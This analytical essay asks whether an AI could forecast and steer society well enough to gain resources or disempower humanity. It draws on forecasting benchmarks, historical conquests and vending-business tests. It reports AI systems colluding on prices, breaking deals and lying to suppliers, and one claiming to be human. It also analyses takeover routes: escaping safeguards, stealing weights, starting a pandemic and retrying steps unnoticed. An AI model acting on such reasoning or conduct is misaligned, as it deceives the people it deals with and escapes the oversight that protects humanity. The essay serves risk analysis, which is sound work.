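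Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the specialists' reasoning was simple and that four questions might reproduce most of it: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions or aid could persuade it to stop. They have not tested this, but if they are right, these questions form a coarse model that is useful for forecasting decades ahead. As with the professor who forecast Poland's economy, much of the specialists' skill was knowing which variables to look at.

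### Six years in the life of a child

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested how well detailed data could predict individual lives rather than large-scale outcomes. They used the Fragile Families study, which had followed several thousand American children from birth. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams received thousands of variables about the children's first nine years and predicted six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

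The best predictions were not very accurate, explaining about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship and about a twentieth of the variation in the other four outcomes. Salganik and colleagues also found that these predictions were only slightly better than those of a benchmark model that used just four variables.

The failure to predict individual lives is no evidence that totals are unpredictable, because independent accidents largely cancel out in a total, as they did in the tray of seeds. This cancellation alone doesn't show that societies are predictable.

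But it isn't evidence that large-scale outcomes are predictable, either. The teams never forecast a total, and a recession could double the number of evictions by hitting all the families at once. Tetlock's specialists also didn't benefit from averaging over millions of people, since a decision to test a bomb may depend on a handful of officials. The two studies differ in their measures of accuracy, the outcomes they covered and how difficult the predictions were meant to be, so comparing them can't show how much aggregation helps. They do show that more data and a shorter horizon don't always make a forecast better.

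The four-variable benchmark predicted almost as well as the best of 160 teams, which had thousands of variables to work with. This result supports both sides of the dispute about AI. It suggests that a planner can predict nearly as well with a coarse model as with a detailed one, but it also supports Barak and Edelman's argument that a clever forecaster gains little over a rule of thumb where the world is hard to predict.

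### AI systems catch up

More skilled people can predict further ahead. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2015 research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that *superforecasters*, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. AI systems now seem nearly as good as superforecasters on questions about the next few months.

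ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so, as Epoch AI notes, a model can't have seen the answers in training. A program generates half the questions from sources such as economic statistics ("dataset" questions), and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites ("market" questions). In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on market questions.

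Forecasters that are statistically indistinguishable may still differ in accuracy, and the human side of the comparison is weak. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with later systems. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, although teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. It also says that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked all 527 forecasters, human and artificial, that ForecastBench had tested by August. After allowing for the number of tests, it found that none had reliably beaten the market price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters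 came closest.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more recent comparison, in which a team of its best human forecasters, the Pros, answers the same questions as a team of the best AI systems, or bots. A result below zero means that the bots were less accurate. The first four results come from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026).

| Tournament | Bots' score against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
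|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–May 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The bots showed no clear progress for a year, and then almost closed the gap with the Pros. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the Pros in mid-2027. The spring tournament suggests this may happen sooner, but the projection was for single models with a standard prompt, and the bot team consisted of specialised systems. The Pros were still ahead on 64 per cent of the 99 shared questions, and they took nine of the top ten places when Metaculus ranked everyone individually.

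On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition open to both people and bots. According to Hindustan Times, AI systems came first, second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also has AI in the top two places. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. A year earlier, Metaculus's own entry had come 37th of 551.

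But one cup is a small sample, and the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. The cup's questions also resolved within about four months. ForecastBench has a similar limitation. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Nobody has tested an AI system's forecasts over 10 or 25 years, because good systems have not existed for that long.

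Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events therefore still stands, but it looks less secure than when they made it. The evidence so far is consistent with the bots either levelling off near the Pros or pulling clearly ahead. Levelling off would suggest that people were already close to the limit for short-range questions, while pulling ahead would mean that people had missed patterns that could be found.

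### Knowing what will happen and knowing what to do

The forecasters in these tests predict what will happen in a world they are not trying to change, so even a perfect score would not show that they can predict the effects of their own actions. A planner has to predict those effects, which in the notation used earlier means estimating P(G | m, a), the chance of reaching the target G from the present macrostate m if it takes action a.

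Choosing an action requires knowing how it changes the chance of an outcome, which can differ from how likely the outcome is if the action happens. For example, a town is likely to flood if its residents stack sandbags, because people stack sandbags when the river is rising. A mayor who concluded from this that sandbags cause floods might mistakenly ban them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes these conditional forecasts from causal ones, which compare what would happen with and without the action while everything else stays the same.

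According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and its researchers think AI is still behind superforecasters on conditional questions. They plan to study causal forecasts with a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. No one can rerun a real country's history this way. A planner that acts may also change the regularities its forecasts depend on, as Lucas warned.

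A planner that forecasts poorly may still steer well by picking goals that need little foresight and adjusting its plans along the way. Records of what people have managed to bring about are therefore better evidence of this ability than forecasting scores, though they are much messier.

### Conquerors with poor maps

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he held the Aztec capital. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 soldiers. Between 1507 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, ports that gave Portugal control over much of the Indian Ocean's trade.

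Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, treats these conquests as precedents in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He argues that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world, even if it starts with very little information and a tiny share of the world's resources, and its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its opponents'. If he is right, a takeover by an AI that starts with few resources is less far-fetched than it sounds.

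The conquerors lacked a detailed model of the societies they attacked, but they learned more as they went. Neither Cortés nor Albuquerque carried out a plan made in Europe. Cortés found two interpreters within weeks and learned through them that many of the Aztecs' subjects and neighbours hated the Aztecs. Tens of thousands of local warriors eventually fought on his side. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520, and his army suffered heavy losses, but he came back the next year with a fleet of small ships for the lake around the city. Albuquerque took Goa, lost it within months and took it again.

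All three men are on the list because they won, but similar expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. Hernando de Soto led about 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States from 1539. He and about half his men died, and the expedition conquered nothing. Albuquerque, who is on the list, failed to take Aden in 1513.

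De Soto's failure is especially informative because he had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, and he used similar weapons and the same tactic of seizing local rulers. In Peru, whoever held the emperor could give orders to the whole empire. The peoples de Soto met later had many chiefs, and capturing one gave him little hold over the next. His coarse model, that whoever captures the ruler controls the country, had worked in Peru because power there was centralised, but it didn't account for how centralised power was.

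Kokotajlo claims only that conquest with little knowledge is occasionally possible, and three cases are enough to show that. The selection would matter more if the claim were that it is reliable. If 30 such expeditions set out and three succeeded (invented numbers), conquest with little knowledge would have worked one time in ten.

Luck is a more serious problem. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed an enormous number of its people, including the new emperor. Pizarro arrived just as a civil war among the Incas was ending. Neither Cortés nor Pizarro had planned these disasters. Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him, so disease can't be the whole explanation, but after criticism on this point Kokotajlo added that his conclusion may hold only in times of chaos and disruption. The invaders could also fail and try again, since Spain and its colonies kept sending ships. An AI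 would not have that advantage if people shut it down after its first failed attempt.

### The war on sparrows

In 1958 the Chinese government told its citizens to exterminate four pests: rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows, which ate grain. People tore down nests and banged pots and pans to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. People may have killed two billion sparrows.

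China's campaign against sparrows met its immediate goal. Within about two years, sparrows had nearly vanished from much of the country. The target was coarse, so nobody had to predict where any particular bird would fly. But the government wanted sparrows gone in order to have more grain, and sparrows also eat insects that eat crops, as some Chinese scientists had warned.

In *Campaigning for Extinction* (2025), Eyal Frank and colleagues estimated the damage by comparing counties whose habitat suited sparrows well, and which therefore lost the most birds, with counties whose habitat suited them less. After the campaign, rice output fell by about 5 per cent more, and wheat output by about 9 per cent more, for each standard deviation of extra suitability. They estimate that the campaign caused roughly a fifth of the drop in crop production during the famine of 1959 to 1961, and almost two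 million deaths.

These estimates assume that nothing else harmed the counties best suited to sparrows more than other counties at the same time. That assumption is a real concern, because the government was also reorganising all of Chinese farming in those years. Estimating a national total from differences between counties requires further assumptions. Still, the direction of the effect is what ecologists would expect, and the government itself replaced sparrows with bedbugs on its list of pests in 1960.

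The government corrected its mistake too late because it was tracking the number of sparrows killed rather than the effect on grain. Dead sparrows were easy to count every day, but the effect on grain appeared only at harvest, and local officials were exaggerating their harvests to please their superiors. The government's model included the grain that sparrows ate but left out the crop-eating insects they also ate. A planner that cared only about killing sparrows would have had no reason to notice this omission, because the famine would not have affected its goal.

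### Smallpox

The World Health Organization began its campaign against smallpox in 1959 with a simple model. If each patient would infect five people when no one is immune, then each infects only one on average when 80 per cent of people are immune. With slightly more immunity, the disease dies out, so the WHO planned to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of people.

In 1967 there were still an estimated 10 to 15 million smallpox cases a year. Average vaccination coverage was a poor guide because vaccinators tended to reach the people who were easy to reach. The virus kept circulating among those they missed, often in crowded districts where each patient infected more than five others.

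A vaccine shortage helped produce a better strategy against smallpox. In eastern Nigeria in December 1966, William Foege and his colleagues did not have enough vaccine for the whole population, so they used missionaries with radios to find cases and then vaccinated the people around each one. Transmission in the region stopped within months, with about half the population vaccinated. The global programme increasingly adopted this method, and in India health workers searched for patients house to house. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

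The new strategy still used a coarse model, but this one tracked where the outbreaks were instead of what share of people had been vaccinated. Vaccinators went wherever new cases were reported, so nobody had to forecast the epidemic years ahead. The disease was also unusually suited to this strategy because its rash was easy to recognise, it had no animal host, and about two weeks passed between one patient's illness and the next, which left time to act.

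Smallpox is a selected case too, because it is the only human disease that anyone has eradicated. Campaigns against yellow fever and malaria began with the same hope. The yellow fever campaign failed because monkeys carry the virus, and the malaria campaign ran into insecticide-resistant mosquitoes, among other problems. The smallpox virus also couldn't study the programme and work out how to evade it, as a human opponent might have.

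Unlike most political goals, smallpox eradication also needed no further steering to maintain, because the disease could not return by itself once the last chain of infection was broken. The only known cases since then were in 1978, when the virus infected a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, and she passed it to her mother.

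## What do current AI systems show?

Smallpox vaccinators could change their plan when cases appeared somewhere unexpected. Similarly, an AI system that strays from its plan needs a model that still works where it ends up. Researchers can check a system's model of a small world that they know completely, such as a street map, but nobody can check its model of the whole world.

### Directions without a map

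Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained neural networks to predict the next turn on routes through Manhattan. Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and the turns between them, but included no map. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, and another from 91 million random walks that ended at the destination.

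For new pairs of starting points and destinations, 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then added detours by giving each move a fixed chance of being replaced with another legal turn, picked at random. The network had to find its way from there. The table shows how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each move | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
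|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 moves. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each move, about a third of such routes would include at least one detour, and about a third failed. A single detour therefore seems to have ruined most of the routes it affected. The network had the feedback it needed, because its input included every turn the taxi had actually made, but it lacked a model that could use that feedback.

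Ordinary tests had missed the problem, because predicting one legal step can take very little knowledge. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all the columns are full. A program that picks a column at random, using no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a stricter test, which compares two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The streets ahead don't depend on how the taxi got there, so the network should accept the same continuations after both routes. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The map the researchers reconstructed from the second network's routes had streets running in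 impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets.

Later research partly overturns their conclusion about that map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the network trained on random walks. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from its internal activity when the taxi was there, with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When they altered that activity to indicate a different intersection, the network usually chose a turn that was right for the new one. This showed that the network had a faithful map and used it to choose turns. Most of its illegal turns happened because it lost track of the taxi's position, especially late in a long trip with the destination still far away, which almost never happened in training. Strengthening the signal for the taxi's true position raised the network's success rate in a harsh detour test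 from 63 to 72 per cent.

The network trained on shortest routes had a poor map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the taxi's position for only 12.7 per cent of intersections, and the network failed their detour test every time. Its skill at finding shortest routes is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which requires only agents that do well at a wide range of goals to have an accurate model.

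Beckmann and colleagues think the training data made the biggest difference. Shortest routes include only trips on which nothing went wrong, while random walks reach many unusual places. Historical records also leave out most of what could have happened, so a planner that learned about society from them might handle ordinary events well but lose track of the situation after its own first unusual action.

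### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict almost perfectly but be useless for other tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' next positions.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the planet's and sun's masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They found five different formulas, all nonsensical. Three of them did not depend on the distance between the planet and its sun.

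This network partly supports the macrostate reply. A planner can predict where the planets will be without the law of gravity, but it needs that law to move a planet, because it has to predict the effect of an extra force.

Vafa and colleagues found evidence of what such networks may learn instead by training one on game records from the board game Othello. When they then had it reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had apparently merged positions that allow the same next moves. This coarse-graining suits predicting legal moves, but it is less suitable for a question such as which player has more pieces, since the answer can differ between two boards with the same legal moves.

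The same kind of merging helped in the taxi network. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network represented intersections similarly when they had the same legal turns. If it confused two of them, its next turn was usually still legal, and it could often identify its true position a few moves later. Merging states that call for the same next step is fairly safe when a planner has time to detect the error.

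The failure with gravity was avoidable. The original network treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, so it had to learn that label 3,000 is next to 3,001. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. Their network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it learned to calculate forces, as Newton had.

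Newton's law explains why a short memory was enough. If the time between observations is short, a planet's last two positions determine the next one, so they form a closed description and earlier positions add nothing. A network with a long memory could instead predict the next position by extending the curve of past positions. Researchers might try these general design changes on other problems, but Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for. A planner studying a society would not know in advance how much history it could ignore.

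### Familiar plans and new ones

MuZero, a program that taught itself to play Go, chess and Atari games, learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. The model predicts only what planning requires, such as rewards, and not what the screen will look like, which is consistent with the principle of value equivalence.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the accuracy of MuZero's learned model. The researchers trained 30 copies of MuZero to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned.

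MuZero's predictions for its own usual behaviour were very accurate one or two steps ahead, but the error grew steadily up to the longest sequences tested, which were ten steps for the pole and the spacecraft and five for Breakout. Its predictions for other behaviour were worse. When He and colleagues ranked every possible short sequence of actions by how likely MuZero was to choose it, the less likely sequences had larger errors in predicted reward.

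In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made large errors when used to evaluate the better behaviour that the same copy of MuZero learned later. A planner using such a model may not find the better plan even if it searches longer, because the model may not rate that plan higher.

The last experiment tested planning itself. MuZero normally has a second network that suggests promising moves, based on what its earlier searches favoured. With these suggestions, planning improved its results with the pole and the spacecraft. Without them, the search began by treating all moves as equally promising, and planning failed completely with the spacecraft and in Breakout and worked only moderately well with the pole. Besides saving time, the suggestions had kept the search close to familiar moves, where the model was accurate.

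This test was harder than normal play because He and colleagues removed MuZero's learned estimates of how good a position is and used random play inside the model instead. They also used three small tasks, so the results may not apply to a program trained at length on Go.

Even so, MuZero can improve by changing its behaviour a little, observing the results, retraining its model and repeating the process. After many rounds, it can play in ways that its first model would have evaluated very inaccurately. A planner that can practise could do the same, but one trying to take control of a country might get little practice.

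### Running a shop

Some tests give an AI system a goal almost as simple as keeping a bedroom warm. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests how well language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) run a simulated vending machine business. Success depends largely on one coarse variable, how much money the business makes. Each task, such as ordering stock, is very simple, but the models' performance often deteriorated over long periods.

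Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, which lasts a simulated year and adds delays and suppliers who try to take advantage of the model. In a competition between three models, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models could email one another and soon began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

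Breaking agreements may be bad conduct, but it isn't evidence of a bad world model. Claude Opus 5 pursued a coarse target for a simulated year and did better than rivals that reacted to it. This is better evidence of steering than a forecasting score, but the market was simulated, its rules didn't change, and the rivals were other AI systems rather than people.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried something similar with a real shop in its San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the model to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, take notes and talk to customers. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop lost money, employees goaded Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial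 loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

These failures probably had different causes. Claudius's claim to be human reflected a wrong picture of its own situation. The loss on the cubes is harder to classify, because a shopkeeper could make the same loss for different reasons. One who doesn't know what a cube cost has a wrong picture, one who knows the cost but gives in to a persistent customer has poor judgement, and one who looked up the cost last week but has since lost track of it has a problem with memory or attention.

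The cause of an agent's failure matters because different causes need different remedies. A better world model wouldn't help an agent that gives in to pressure, and a notebook wouldn't help one that records false information. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests language models on running vending operations at several sites, notes that final results reveal little about why an agent did well or badly. Some newer tests therefore also trace gains and losses to particular actions.

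In the second phase of Anthropic's experiment, newer models and better tools made the shop profitable. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, even as the business added machines in New York and London. One of the new tools was software for keeping records about customers, which suggests some of the earlier trouble came from poor record-keeping. But Anthropic changed the models and tools over the same period, so we can't tell how much each helped. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained significant obstacles.

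The difference between a wrong picture and poor judgement matters more when an agent can do real damage. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several hacking incidents in 2026 involving autonomous AI agents, including some in which agents being tested reached real organisations. An agent might do this because it mistakes a real network for part of the test, or because it knows the network is real and carries on anyway.

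### Success half the time

The research organisation METR measures how long a task can be before an AI system becomes unreliable at it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an AI system's chance of success from that time. The *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, and the *80 per cent time horizon* is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system can keep working.

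For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR's original estimates were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. To be right 80 per cent of the time, GPT-5 needed tasks that were about five and a half times shorter. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through these two points, is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/137)^0.81)

where t is the length of the task in minutes. The other figures in the table come from extending this curve, and METR did not measure them.

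| Chance of success | Length of task for a human expert |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |

METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The last row is therefore only a rough guide.

The gap between 50 and 80 per cent matters much more when a plan has several stages. Suppose a plan has ten stages, each as hard as a 25-minute task, which GPT-5 completes 80 per cent of the time, and the planner can't repair a failure at any stage. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If each stage succeeded only half the time, the chance would be 0.1 per cent. To complete the whole plan 80 per cent of the time, the planner would have to succeed at each stage about 98 per cent of the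 time. On this curve, GPT-5 could do that only if each stage were as easy as a task that takes little more than a minute.

Feedback can help, because a planner that notices a failure may be able to try again. But on METR's tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again could therefore raise its success rate to about 67 per cent at most. If each attempt instead had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, five attempts would raise the chance of succeeding at least once to 97 per cent.

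These results are evidence about steering a society only to the extent that the tasks resemble it. METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can usually check the result. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when someone judges the quality of the whole result than when it is checked automatically.

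The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) expanded its collection, its estimate rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and fell by 57 per cent for one version of GPT-4. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. If so, shortening a task within that range would barely improve a system's reliability, and the 90 per cent figure in the table is probably too high.

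Newer models are much better than GPT-5, but it is harder to measure by how much. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50 per cent horizon. If horizons double every four months, the five-and-a-half-fold gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons amounts to a delay of about ten months. Next year's models would then complete 80 per cent of the time a task that a leading model completes half the time today.

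That forecast is most likely to hold for tasks with a clear right answer. In November 2026 METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. But progress was uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

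Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this weakness also appears in ordinary work. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. The data cover only a few months at one company, so the slow growth may not last.

Some tasks in a plan to steer a society would give quick, clear results, and others would not. A computer can check at once whether a program runs or a payment has arrived, but it may take years to find out whether a new law has made a government more stable, and people may still disagree about the answer. Training by trial and error works best with quick, clear feedback, so current systems are likely to be least reliable at the parts of the plan where mistakes take longest to discover.

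## Are "resources acquired" and "humans disempowered" targets of this kind?

People who make the macrostate reply often have two outcomes in mind: an AI gains a great deal of money, computing power or energy, or it leaves humans unable to stop it. Both descriptions omit nearly all the detail of the world, but that doesn't mean a coarse model can predict the outcomes. "The ball leaves by the left-hand gap" also omits nearly all the detail, and no coarse model can predict that outcome after a dozen bounces.

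Suppose one planner wants assets worth a billion dollars, and another wants to overpower humanity by force so that no government or group of people can overrule it.

| Condition | A billion dollars | Humanity overpowered by force |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | Fairly good in ordinary business, where prices, costs and today's balance say a lot about next month's; poor in a crash | Poor wherever the outcome depends on who notices the attempt or which officers obey orders |
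| Speed and clarity of feedback | The planner can read its balance every day | Often slow or misleading, because opponents hide their strength |
| Reversibility | The planner can usually make up a loss | A failed attempt may end with people shutting the planner down |
| Opposition | Mainly competitors, who want customers rather than the planner's defeat | Nearly everyone, once they know |
| Partial success | Half a billion is still useful | Control of half the world's armies may mean war with the other half |
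| Holding the result | Only until the planner spends the money | Indefinitely, unless no humans survive |

On every row of the table, making a billion dollars suits a coarse model better than overpowering humanity does. A few thousand people have made that much without a detailed model of the economy, though far more have tried and failed. The two targets are equally coarse, but a planner trying to overpower humanity would get less help from feedback and have to rely more on its predictions.

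### Why resources are a convenient target

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many AI systems would seek resources whatever their final goals, because money and computing power help with a huge range of goals. This argument is known as *instrumental convergence*. *Existential Indifference* (2026) restates Bostrom's version, in which a capable system with almost any final goal may also discover that staying switched on helps it reach that goal.

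Instrumental convergence is about what an AI would want, not whether it could get it, but it also makes prediction less important. A planner that doesn't know which of its projects will work can collect money now and choose between them later.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that broad goals such as "power" or "resource acquisition" would make the number of possible plans explode, so an AI obsessed with one goal would be astronomically unlikely to achieve everything it needed to exterminate humanity. A broad goal does rule out very few actions, but a planner that can check its bank balance doesn't have to compare every possible plan. It can start several businesses and close those that lose money. The objection is stronger for a goal such as "power", because the planner has no equivalent number to check.

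The size of the target matters too. A planner that started with a billion dollars and doubled its money every year would have about a trillion after ten years, and governments would probably have taken an interest long before then. If it wanted most of the world's computing power, it would have to reduce everyone else's share. Acquiring resources on that scale has many of the same difficulties as overpowering humanity.

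Yudkowsky and Soares expect the two outcomes to happen together. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they write that rushing to build smarter-than-human AI will most likely end with the AI consuming the Earth for resources and wiping out humanity in the process. Such an AI would not need disempowerment as a separate goal, but it would still have to deal with people who tried to stop it, unless it was already too powerful for their resistance to matter.

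### Where does disempowerment begin?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes disempowered humans as unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The word "meaningfully" leaves it unclear how much control people must lose to count as disempowered. The paper also distinguishes *absolute* disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from *relative* disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have a shrinking share of influence.

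Suppose the economy grows twentyfold while the share of income that goes to humans falls from 100 to 10 per cent, with the rest going to AI systems. If the population stays the same, the average person's income doubles. Kulveit and colleagues would consider this outcome an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's living standards fell, but someone who cares mainly about living standards might think it was good overall.

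Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that someone who shows that AI systems might seize vast power must still show that humans would be disempowered as a result. In Bales's example, AI systems have gained most of the world's income, but people can afford more than they could before.

An unclear boundary makes it hard for a planner to tell when it has succeeded. In 2003 an American-led invasion brought down the Iraqi government in about three weeks, but an insurgency continued for years. A more specific target, such as "no human can switch me off", would still be hard to check, because anyone with a secret way to switch the planner off would have good reason to hide it.

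"No humans are alive" has a much clearer boundary. Like the eradication of smallpox, it would also need no further steering once achieved. But achieving it would require finding more than eight billion people, and the planner would first need machines to replace the workers who run its power stations and make its chips.

### Ten steps and three routes

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their argument with a story about an AI called Sable, which, among other things, escapes its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus (2025) objects in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Sable could fail at any of these steps, and that each one gives people a chance to stop it. For example, better security at AI companies would make the copy harder to steal, and better security at laboratories would make a pandemic harder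 to start.

Suppose a plan has ten necessary steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of success if the earlier ones have worked. (All the probabilities here are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.) The chance that all ten succeed is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent

A common reply is that the AI doesn't depend on any single plan. If it has three independent routes of this kind, the chance that at least one works is

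1 − (1 − 0.35)³ ≈ 72 per cent

With ten independent routes, the chance of success would be about 99 per cent. A planner can therefore get a very good chance from many mediocre plans, but only if they fail for different reasons and one failure doesn't ruin the others. The table shows what happens when those conditions don't hold and the planner tries one route at a time.

| How the routes are connected | Three routes | Unlimited routes |
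|---|---|---|
| No connection | 72% | Almost 100% |
| Five of the ten steps are the same for every route | 55% | 59% |
| Each failure has a 50% chance of closing all the other routes | 50% | 52% |
| Each failure has a 90% chance of closing all the other routes | 37% | 37% |
| All the routes fail for the same reason | 35% | 35% |

The shared steps might include getting out of the developer's computers unnoticed. If the planner can't do that, having many ways to make a weapon afterwards won't help. The plans probably also rely on the same world model. If that model is badly wrong about how governments respond to emergencies, every plan that depends on their response could fail.

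The claim that an AI could think of many plans is therefore plausible but proves little on its own. Someone who makes it also has to explain why the plans would fail independently of one another, and why people wouldn't notice the first failure and block the remaining plans.

Being able to retry a step helps more than having three routes. If the planner can try each step twice, and the attempts are independent, its chance at each step rises to 99 per cent and the whole plan's chance of success rises to 90 per cent. Retries are often possible when the goal is to make money, because a company can launch a second product after the first one fails. In a secret attempt to seize power, the planner can retry a step only if nobody noticed the first failure or nobody could do anything about it.

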